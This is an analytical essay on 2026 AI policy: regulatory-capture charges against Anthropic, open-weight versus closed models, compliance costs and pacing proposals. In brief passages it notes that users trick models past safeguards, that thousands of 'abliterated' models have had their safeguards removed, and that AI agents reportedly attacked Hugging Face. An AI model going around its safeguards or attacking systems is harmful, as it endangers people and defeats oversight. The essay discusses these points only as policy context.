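thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have let evaluators in but have not yet given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. The American Conservative alleges that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It claims that METR gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an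 evaluator. Such ties would give the public a reason to distrust the evaluators. They would also make the evaluators poorly suited to policing a cartel, since OpenAI would be unlikely to rely on evaluators with ties to Anthropic to find out whether Anthropic was cheating.

Catching a lab that breaks an agreement achieves little unless the lab is then punished. A lab that breaks a voluntary promise faces bad publicity and perhaps a renewed race, but a law with fines would punish it more effectively. This is one reason critics can find a pacing law more worrying than a pledge.

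The labs would have the most trouble with barriers to entry. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, but several of those that can, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are Chinese companies that publish their weights. If American labs slowed down and these developers didn't, customers could switch to the Chinese models. A cartel in this position would try to bring the outsiders in or shut them out. The American Conservative says Amodei is doing both, by seeking coordination with China while supporting export controls on chips, and raises the possibility that open-source models are the real target of his rules.

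But someone who sincerely feared advanced AI would also want to include the outsiders, because a slowdown that leaves out several capable developers gives little protection. The labs' efforts to cover everyone are therefore very weak evidence of their motives.

### A $5 million rule, and a duty that money cannot meet

Most safety rules cost a large company roughly as much as a small one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework proposed in June 2026, would require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, evaluate each model's capabilities and risks, issue regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If these duties cost $5 million a year, they would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.

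| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% |
| $20 million | $5 million | 25% |

The burden is 500 times heavier for the smaller company. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn relays, so the cost would be less than 0.01 percent of its revenue. A cost of 25 percent of revenue would wipe out the profits of most small companies, and investors who expected it might never fund them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) calls the result a barrier to entry, because Anthropic can staff a complex compliance programme and a ten-person start-up cannot. The article compares this to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs.

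The gap can widen over time. Jake Gold, a software engineer who wants more open weights, argues in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) that every incident adds a rule and nobody ever removes one. If the cost of compliance doubled to $10 million, the large company would pay 0.1 percent of its revenue and the small one 50 percent.

Start-ups might not have to pay the $5 million. A company with $20 million in revenue is unlikely to be training a frontier model from scratch, so a rule that covered only those models would probably not apply to it. Lawmakers can also exempt smaller firms, and Amodei says many of the rules he has supported do so. If companies with less than $500 million in revenue were exempt, the $5 million would be at most 1 percent of revenue for any company that had to pay it. Congress can therefore keep open-weight developers reasonably safe from this kind of exclusion if it writes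 the law carefully.

The other problem affects a company as rich as Meta as much as a start-up, so exempting small firms wouldn't solve it. A developer can meet some safety duties only if it still controls the model. A rule might require developers to watch for customers who are planning cyberattacks and close their accounts, or to withdraw a model if someone finds a serious flaw. A closed lab can do these things by hiring more staff, but a developer that has published its weights can't do them at all. The rule slightly raises the closed lab's costs, in Salop and Scheffman's terms, but makes the open-weights developer's product illegal.

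Other duties affect open and closed developers more equally. An open-weight developer can test a model before publishing it, pay an independent evaluator and report the results. A government can block a dangerous open model if it acts before the release. The effect of a duty to protect weights from theft depends on how lawmakers write it. Anthropic's framework treats model weights as valuable targets for attackers. A developer could reasonably guard its weights until it decided to publish them, but a permanent duty to keep them secret would effectively ban open weights.

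A government that wants developers to monitor and withdraw models must either exempt open-weight models, which may be the ones that worry it most, or apply the duties to everyone and effectively prohibit publishing weights. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) similarly argues that a slowdown can reach data centres and models that people use over the internet, but not files already on thousands of machines.

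The Trump administration appeared to exempt open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework when it briefed companies in August 2026, according to Fortune. Under the framework, developers could hand over a state-of-the-art model up to 30 days before release. Some observers thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. It also seemed to cover the open-weight models that worried Washington most.

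### The charge from 2023 to 2026

The accusation became prominent in autumn 2023, around the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture the regulation of AI. He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who had called for a pause in AI development, and said that Tegmark and other prominent worriers were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. LeCun was treating Tegmark and these other worriers as Yandle's Baptists. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were stirring up fear that AI could cause human extinction.

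The main rules in dispute at the time were fairly light. President Biden had just signed an executive order that singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and critics called the threshold arbitrary. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* illustrates the critics' view with hammers, which a government can either require a licence to buy or let everyone have while punishing assault. Platformer itself concluded that some safety rules are not regulatory capture, since challengers to the big companies were also asking for government intervention.

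In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, made the same charge when he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of concealing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing, with the government able to block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would again accuse his company of trying to lock in its dominance, and the Washington Examiner's article did so the following month.

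Gavin Baker, an investor, went further that August on the podcast "All-In", which Sacks co-hosts. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, with the US government, who could use very powerful AI. The claim is second-hand, and an Anthropic spokeswoman called it "Complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not personally denied it. He warned that a regulator for AI would be like a "DMV", the state offices where American drivers wait for their licences, and that models would be held up awaiting approval while China carried on without such constraints.

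Mark Zuckerberg applied the charge to a much milder measure, the White House's plan for voluntary testing before release. Il Foglio reports that he spoke of regulatory capture in an interview with the Financial Times in late July. He doubted that the leading labs had any interest in seeing an open-source model succeed. The objection looks weaker now that the plan appears not to have covered open-weight models, though he had reason to worry about who would influence it later. Meta had also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in a non-binding agreement on pre-release government testing at Bletchley in 2023. Il Foglio notes that Meta had recently released a closed model, Muse Spark, citing security.

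After its account of the railways, The American Conservative draws a parallel with a plan from the Great Depression. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations should keep prices high with the government's help. His plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, which the article compares with the threshold for a "frontier" company today. Swope's ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which industries wrote codes of fair competition. Exempting small firms does not by itself make a cartel harmless, because large firms that control most of a market can still restrict it.

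### Insincere, biased or exclusionary

These critics make three different accusations, often in the same paragraph. The crudest is that the labs knowingly exaggerate the danger of AI to get rules that help them. Sacks's remark about fear-mongering and Ng's comments on extinction both imply this. A subtler accusation is that the labs are sincere but their interests have biased their judgement. Amodei might honestly fear a catastrophe and still unconsciously see the measures Anthropic can accept as the most urgent. The third accusation is that the labs' rules would keep competitors out, whatever the labs believe.

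There is little evidence of deliberate lying. Amodei warned the Senate about dangerous misuse of AI in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company with less to protect. Albergotti, who had spent many years judging corporate claims, thought Amodei and Clark were sincere. Gold also believes Amodei, and points out that he supported chip export controls that shrink Anthropic's own market.

The diaries would not refute the accusation of bias, since biased people are usually sincere. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He concludes that the industry should not police itself. To clear Amodei of bias, people with no stake in any lab would have to look at the same evidence and independently propose the same rules. Anthropic's interests would then explain little of why he supports the rules.

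Safety rules might exclude competitors even if the people writing them are honest. A panel of scientists who were thinking about misuse and not about competition could write a monitoring duty that no open-weight developer can meet. Gold expects frontier labs to help write any safety law because nobody else understands the technical details well enough, and he thinks the law will then protect their position, however decent their intentions. The Washington Examiner also says its objection holds regardless of Amodei's motives.

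This makes the exclusion charge the easiest to test and the hardest to answer with reassurances. Nobody can verify Amodei's motives, but economists can count how many firms leave a market after a rule takes effect, and lawmakers can change a rule that does unnecessary damage. Evidence is needed to determine whether existing agreements and laws have shut rivals out. By answering that everything depends on what the regulation contains, Amodei at least accepts that people should judge it by its effects.

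The critics who accuse Amodei of self-interest also have financial interests. Nvidia, whose chips run open models, has committed $26 billion to building open models of its own, according to Il Foglio, and Baker is a professional investor. Dismissing Amodei's warnings about open weights because of self-interest would therefore also mean dismissing their warnings about him.

### From distrust to staying out

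People who believe any version of the charge will tend to discount what the labs tell them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If labs would warn the public 90 percent of the time when the model was dangerous and 30 percent of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the estimate to 25 percent. If they would warn the public 90 percent of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

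But it should not push the estimate below 10 percent. A warning is uninformative if the person giving it would do so whether or not the danger was real, but critics sometimes conclude from this that the danger must be invented. The critics also have evidence that doesn't depend on any lab's word. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company built around open models.

Even open-weights advocates who take the danger seriously may hesitate to sign a safety agreement, because their signatures would help the closed labs. If a well-known open-weight developer joined a pact among three closed labs, the pact would look like the considered view of the industry rather than a cartel. The developer would then find it awkward to object if Congress later turned the pact into law.

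Hassabis has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. TNW, a technology news site, points out that the more than 3,000 firms this authority oversees also fund it and have representatives on its board. A body for frontier AI might have only a handful of members, each with far more influence. An open-weight developer that joined could be permanently outvoted. But if it stayed away, the closed labs would write the standards without it, which Gold says always happens.

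Joining would also hurt open-weight developers more than closed labs. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models, and an agreement restricts such models to approved customers for six months. The closed lab can still sell to banks and government agencies, and can use its model to help build the next one. The open-weight developer can do the same only if it behaves like a closed lab, and by the time it can release its model, a better one may have made the release much less valuable. The delay would also hurt users who need an open model because the safeguards on closed ones get in the way. According to The American Conservative, this happened to Hugging Face when it wanted help analysing the July attack, and it turned from Anthropic's models to the open-weight model GLM. A 30-day wait for testing would be a far smaller burden, and roughly the same for both companies.

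Safety advocates might reply that the sacrifice need only last until safety research catches up, but critics doubt that it would end then. In "Crisis and Leviathan" (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments take on new powers in emergencies and give up only some of them afterwards. For example, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways in 1887 and abolished it only in 1995. The American Conservative's other example, the National Recovery Administration, shows that emergency institutions can end, though it may take a lawsuit. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the agency's codes in 1935, after two years.

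Gold asks Amodei to call instead for a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public, and he would accept this as proof that a slowdown was not a way to protect incumbents. Labs would earn less from each new model, so they would have less reason to hurry. He claims that nobody could game or dodge this law. But it would not cover internal models, so a lab could comply by keeping its best model to itself, which is the outcome Zuckerberg considers most dangerous.

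Companies that distrust safety agreements sometimes sign them anyway. Meta signed the White House accord in September 2026, two months after Zuckerberg complained of capture, perhaps because the accord was voluntary and left the company free to publish what it liked. Resistance is likely to be stronger when an agreement can delay or prevent a release.

The prisoner's dilemma that supposedly traps the labs is also a poor model of these critics. In that dilemma, each lab prefers a joint slowdown to a race, but does better still by racing while the others hold back. Verification can make cooperation possible because labs can resume racing as soon as they catch another lab cheating. Someone who believes the slowdown is a cartel prefers the race even if every member keeps its word. Embedded evaluators would not persuade that person to join, because the evaluators would make the agreement more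 likely to last.

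## The reply from closed labs and safety advocates

Amodei agrees that concentrated AI power is dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and recalls that companies have captured states before, for instance in America's Gilded Age. His critics have much the same fear, but they disagree with him about whether publishing weights would help much and how much harm it would do.

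### What Anthropic asked for on 27 July

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that the two leading closed labs were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic didn't, so the fullest statement of the closed labs' case is the one Amodei wrote for Anthropic on 27 July.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models of this kind a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that such a ban would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most.

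His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. That government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so it hardly matters which weights Chinese companies publish. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Banning American businesses from using a model wouldn't stop the attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

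He supported three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

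He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing entirely. He also thought testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

Amodei agreed with much of the open-weights letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Like the signatories, he wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation. But he rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a pandemic virus quickly while defenders might need years to develop a defence.

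Critics found this odd in a week when an open Chinese model had helped Hugging Face defend itself against hackers, according to The AI Daily Brief. But that one success is weak evidence about defending against viruses, and Amodei had objected only to the word "necessarily". He wanted testing to settle the question.

Whether such a test would be neutral depends on what the testers ask. Suppose two developers submit identical models that could help with a serious cyberattack without filters. The closed lab runs filters on its own servers that block nearly all such requests. The open-weight developer supplies the same filters, but the testers have to assume that some users will delete them. If the testers ask whether people could do serious harm with the model as released, the closed model may pass, but the open one will fail.

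An open-weights advocate could fairly call this a test that open models fail by design. A safety advocate could answer that the difference is real, because the open model is easier to misuse. Testing both models without their filters would treat them alike, but it might prevent the closed lab from selling a model that it can control. The Washington Examiner already lists Amodei's proposed power to block models that fail testing under "open-source restrictions".

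### Who has the chips

In a reply to Gavin Baker on X on 15 August, Amodei made his broader case. He called the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely a "false choice". In his view, AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more compute. Kahn reports that Amodei did not mean the industry would shrink to a single firm or a handful.

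Compute also matters after training. Suppose one copy of a published model needs eight chips. A university with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a lab with 800,000 chips can run 100,000. The university is better off than before, but the lab can still run 10,000 times as many copies. In his June essay, Amodei imagined AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. If the power AI gives depends mainly on how many copies someone can run, people who download a model get very little of it. The lab can also use its chips to train the next model.

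Amodei conceded that open weights "do help some". But he thought they would only shift power somewhat towards whoever has the most chips, which roughly means the frontier labs and perhaps hardware suppliers. Nvidia, which led the open-weights letter, is one of those suppliers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that companies selling chips and cloud services profit when the models that run on them are cheap. He notes that neither Nvidia nor Microsoft is giving away its own main products, and quotes David Manheim's remark that the letter's signatories looked more like "a cartel of incentive-aligned firms" than people taking a moral stand.

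The open-weights side has a good answer to the argument about chips, which is that a check on power doesn't have to make everyone equally powerful. The imagined company in Bangalore would have needed only enough chips to run its own copy of a model through the Fable 5 shutdown, not as many as Anthropic has. If a cloud provider had cut it off, it could have moved the weights to another.

There is also a tension in Amodei's position. If power follows chips, someone who fears concentration might want to spread chips more widely. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He also wants to restrict distillation, one of the main ways developers with fewer chips keep up. These policies make sense if, as he believes, the worst outcome is an authoritarian state taking the lead, but they would deliberately leave AI in the hands of fewer states. Alberto recounts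 that after Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

### Constraining the leaders by law

Amodei would rather restrain the most powerful AI companies than try to make everyone else equally powerful. In his August post, he wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. Someone who sues a large company does not need to match its power if the judge follows the law.

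He also applies this to governments, suggesting in the June essay that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI officials are using in the case. That would address Zuckerberg's example of the one person with a superintelligent lawyer, at least when the opponent is the state, without requiring anyone to publish weights.

In June, Amodei proposed regulating AI companies in the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds, and the law would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's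 accompanying legislative proposal would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal also includes a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

Amodei wrote that the authorities should be able to block or reverse a release. They can ground an unsafe aircraft or make a closed lab switch off a model, but they can't reverse the publication of weights. Regulators would therefore have reason to be stricter with open-weight models before release. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) criticizes Amodei for ignoring the combined pressure that mandatory testing and weight-security rules would put on open releases. In later statements he addressed the testing but did not explain when a developer could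 stop guarding its weights and publish them.

In September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he moved from testing models to slowing their development. Besides the antitrust waiver for labs in democratic countries, he proposed four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express). But he thought regulating all US frontier companies would work best, because it would also cover those that refused to cooperate.

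Some critics suspected that Amodei's plan was aimed at open weights. The blog post *dario, please!* (POP RDI; RET;, 2026) treats regulating open-source models as the real goal of his essay, although The American Conservative points out that he did not mention them.

Amodei had already partly answered this in his August post, arguing that Anthropic's proposals would slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He cited exemptions for small firms and a testing process that would be more rigorous at the frontier than behind it. He said Anthropic's preferred form of pacing, which would limit the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", would hurt the frontier labs' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers.

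Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability scale and the best open-weight model scores 90. If a pacing rule let the leader gain one point a month and the open-weight developer three, the open-weight developer would catch up in five months. A cartel would want the opposite, and Mowshowitz complains that critics loudly object that competitors are being shut out even when a proposal puts extra burdens only on the leading companies.

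However, the limit would apply to the open-weight developer once it caught up, because its next model would be at the frontier. It might apply sooner, since Amodei's November proposals cover companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Somebody would also have to decide where the frontier was. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

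Some of the November proposals address what Zuckerberg fears most, that a lab will keep its best models to itself. Open-weight releases by other developers can't prevent this. Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block training and internal use as well as public release. He also proposes that a lab wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, though it can still use the new model for safety and security research during that time. If the rule worked, a leading lab couldn't use its private models to pull further ahead as quickly.

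All of this depends on institutions strong enough to stand up to the labs, and open-weights advocates doubt that they will be. Howard feared that a company would know more than its regulators. It might also use its own AI to lobby, litigate and draft rules faster than any agency could respond. ChinaTalk puts funding for CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, at $10 million. At its August rate, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 80 minutes.

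Amodei also can't count on the public to trust regulators. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he thinks ordinary people suspect both companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". If a company captured the regulator, the regulator could protect that company's lead, but weights that people had already downloaded would still work.

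Safety advocates can reply that a captured government could still seize the chips of people with open weights or punish them for running a forbidden model. Open weights would make such a government's task harder, but they wouldn't remove the need for working courts and elections.

### A release that nobody can undo

Safety advocates' main argument is that nobody can recall published weights. A lab that publishes a dangerous model therefore can't correct the mistake, whereas if it holds back a harmless one, people lose a year's use of it if the lab publishes it a year later.

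The risk also builds up with each release. If each open release of a frontier model had a 1 percent chance of being a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in 70 releases would be about 50 percent. Closed labs make mistakes too, and a closed model can do harm before anyone notices, but its developer can then switch it off.

Safeguards are harder to keep in place on open-weight models. Closed labs often use classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic uses them against bioweapons requests because users can sometimes trick the main model into answering. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that classifiers give no meaningful protection once people run a model on their own hardware. Many people want models without safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2025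 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" turned up some 7,000 models that users had altered to remove their safeguards.

Amodei still hopes that open weights can be made safer. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular ways of training models, and says that testing should show whether the risks are manageable. Mowshowitz argues that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", although he admits that they become dangerous at a higher level of capability than he expected.

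He also argues that releasing very dangerous models would leave everyone less free than keeping them private. Governments would not tolerate such models on thousands of private computers for long, and would start watching what people did with their computers. At best this would mean "some portion of a panopticon", and at worst an authoritarian state.

The open-weights side can answer that concentration may be permanent too. Amodei himself fears that AI could make repression permanent, and a company or government that gained lasting control could not be expected to give it up. Whether caution about irreversible mistakes favours closed models therefore depends on which mistake is more likely and which would be worse.

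Withholding a model may also delay criminals less than the argument implies. In July 2026 Mowshowitz expected open models to match Mythos's abilities within about a year, whether or not Anthropic released Mythos's weights. A delay could still be useful if people used it to fix vulnerable software, but it would not permanently keep criminals from getting the capability.

Some safety advocates are less concerned about open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on them. It argues that open weights probably won't last, and that waiting for this to become clear is better than spending political effort on a ban. It also says that when safety proposals are incompatible with open weights, their proponents regard the incompatibility as collateral damage. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* even credits open-weight models with reducing the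 risk of an AI takeover, because safety researchers can work with them and they make the public more aware of AI.

### Mowshowitz's dilemma

Mowshowitz made a harder version of the case in response to the FRONTIER Act, a bill by a Democrat and a Republican in Congress. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The first analysis he saw found that the bill would not kill open source but still called it awful, because a regulator could later change the thresholds. He had not yet read the bill closely, but he thought the objection would apply to any serious bill.

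He argued that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. If even one possible model would cause a catastrophe once public, a law that guaranteed the right to publish every model would guarantee the right to publish that one.

The logic is sound if such a model is possible and nothing done after its release could contain it. Howard would dispute the second condition, since he would rather control dangerous uses and equipment than the models. Mowshowitz thinks such controls stop working past some level of capability, because people can prepare only for the attacks they have thought of. Konwinski and others who already accept some exceptions can escape the dilemma more easily, by giving up the absolute right and arguing about where the line should be. The dilemma is hardest for people who reject every exception,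 since they have to accept the catastrophe or deny that it could happen.

Even advocates who would accept a narrow exception have reason to worry that it will grow. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. Nobody could do this for open weights, so the bill leaves them out. Mowshowitz calls this an "unprincipled exception" and recognizes that advocates will fear a future Congress removing it, since developers of open models couldn't comply. He replies that a government that wanted to ban open weights already has other ways to do so, as the Fable 5 order showed with a closed model.

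That is only partly reassuring. The Fable 5 order drew wide objections because it was so irregular. A permanent testing agency would have staff, a budget and clear legal authority to refuse approval, so a later administration could expand its work with much less opposition. Amodei's own proposals also expanded. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and warned that stronger measures might follow if AI came to resemble nuclear material. By the end of November he wanted it to be able to block training too. He proposed applying this new power to companies at or near the frontier, which would include a successful open-weight developer.

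## Do open weights spread power in practice?

Amodei's argument that power depends on who has the chips has support from people with no wish to protect closed labs. *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, argues that publishing AI models leaves the power of large technology companies mostly intact and may even add to it. They take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general, but they think people expect far too much of it. When they wrote the paper, Widder was at Carnegie Mellon University, Whittaker at the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and West at the AI Now Institute, a research group. A later version appeared in *Nature*.

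### What stays closed when the weights are open

An AI product takes compute, data, skilled people, software tools and a way to reach customers. A developer uses most of these to produce the weights. Widder and colleagues accept that publishing the weights does some good by letting outsiders reuse the model, build on it and inspect it to some extent. But outsiders don't get the means to make the next model, and they have to find their own chips to run this one. Even the most open non-commercial projects, which also publish their training data and thorough documentation, usually rent their compute from large technology companies.

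According to the paper, people misjudge this because they think of open-source software. A programmer with a laptop can read many open-source programs, change them and rebuild them from scratch. Nobody can rebuild a large AI model that way, and its code doesn't reveal how it will behave. The developer has already made many of the important choices during training, such as what the model learns from.

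Large companies can also gain from openness. Suppose a cloud company gives away a good model. Start-ups that adopt it rent the company's servers, and outside programmers fix its faults and write tools for it without pay. The company can use those improvements in its own products, and its way of doing things becomes the standard. Technology companies have long used open-source software this way. Widder and colleagues wrote their paper after noticing that the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation often came from the companies that such AI was supposed to threaten.

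It is suspicious that large companies gain from open weights, but this doesn't show that nobody else does. If Nvidia sells more chips because hospitals can download a model, the hospitals may be better off too. Large companies also compete with each other, so one might give away a model to weaken another. For example, a release by Meta could reduce OpenAI's power without reducing Meta's.

The paper's strongest claim was that, with few exceptions, only a handful of large technology corporations can build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. This looks less true than it did in 2023. Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, came close to the best closed models. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, so newcomers can evidently enter the market if they raise billions of dollars.

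### Four kinds of democratization

Whether open weights spread power also depends on what kind of power people mean. "Democratising AI" (Elizabeth Seger et al., 2023) sets out four aims of democratization. Of these, publishing weights helps most with use and least with governance.

Open weights only partly widen who can develop AI models. Cursor built its coding model on Kimi, and Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own Inkling model. Both companies saved a great deal of work, but they started from a model that only a few organizations could have made.

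The benefits are harder to trace. Users of a free or cheap model save money, and some build profitable businesses on it. The developer gives up income it might have earned from them, but releasing the weights doesn't distribute the profits that AI companies do make.

Governance means deciding what developers build, what data they use and which risks they take. People who download K3 can ignore Moonshot's wishes about how to use it, but they have no say in whether Moonshot trains or publishes a successor. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Seger's conclusion that most releases fail to democratize profits and governance.

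An advocate of the anti-concentration case can accept all this, because the case relies mainly on people being able to leave a gatekeeper and doesn't require everyone to have a vote at Moonshot. But the advocate can't claim that open weights make AI democratic in general, and someone who mainly wants public control of AI will also need laws or public institutions.

### A fifth of the work for 4 percent of the money

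In July 2026 Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, said that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but earn only 4 percent of the revenue. Its announcement doesn't include a method for either figure, and the two probably come from different studies.

The 4 percent matches an earlier paper, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens, the fragments of words that models process and customers pay for, and 96 percent of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models on average, as Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

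These numbers are consistent with each other. If open models handle 20 percent of tokens for 4 percent of the revenue, closed models earn six times as much per token. If open models handled a third of tokens for the same 4 percent, closed models would have to earn twelve times as much. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's report for 20 percent of usage, not a third. The one-third figure resembles the result of a separate study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, which PaperAgent summarizes in *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*.

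Both usage figures are now out of date for OpenRouter. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, posted in June 2026 and updated in August, Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1 percent of the tokens he could classify. This is broadly in line with the congressional investigators' figure of 60 percent for American usage in August. Open models have therefore gone from a small minority of tokens on OpenRouter to a clear majority in about a year.

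OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, though. It handled only about 1 percent of global spending on running AI models when Nagle and Yue studied it. Nagle told MIT Sloan that its customers go there to switch easily between models, so they are more willing than most to try open ones. The data also leave out direct purchases from closed labs, such as a bank's large contract with OpenAI. Both factors make open models' share look larger than it is. The data also omit the private use that the congressional investigators warned about, which makes that share look smaller.

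Mozilla also surveyed more than 950 developers and found that 79 percent used open models, but only 51 percent had put one into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. This 12-point gap in production use is much smaller than the revenue gap. But the survey counts developers, not how much they use each model, so a developer who uses an open model once a week counts as much as one who runs a company on it.

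### What a small share of revenue can mean

Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI work, 80 from closed models at $6 each and 20 from open models at $1 each. Open models receive $20 of the $500 spent, or 4 percent, while their users save $100 compared with closed prices, five times what they paid. The low prices that save users this money can also leave open models with very little revenue.

The effect of open models could be even larger. If closed labs would have charged $8 without open models, the customers who stayed with closed labs saved another $160. Statistics on open models' share of usage or revenue would not show this saving.

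But the same 4 percent could mean that open models hardly compete with closed ones. Customers might use open models only for trivial jobs, while closed labs charge whatever they like for difficult work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95 percent of companies' queries, with the other 5 percent perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. If those 5 percent were the most important queries, the closed labs would still have a lot of power.

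Low revenue makes it harder for open developers to pay for their next model. In the example, the closed labs have 24 times as much money to spend on training. Open models can therefore be very good for users even while only a few companies can build frontier models, much as Widder and colleagues expected.

### Who is downloaded

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of who supplies open models. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to better data than the public has.

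Raw download counts are misleading because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and their main results include only downloads of models less than a year old.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. By 2025 their share had become marginal, and the share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from 20 percent to more than half. The shift holds even when the study credits each adapted model to the developer of the original. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent, while individuals and international online groups had a larger share than either.

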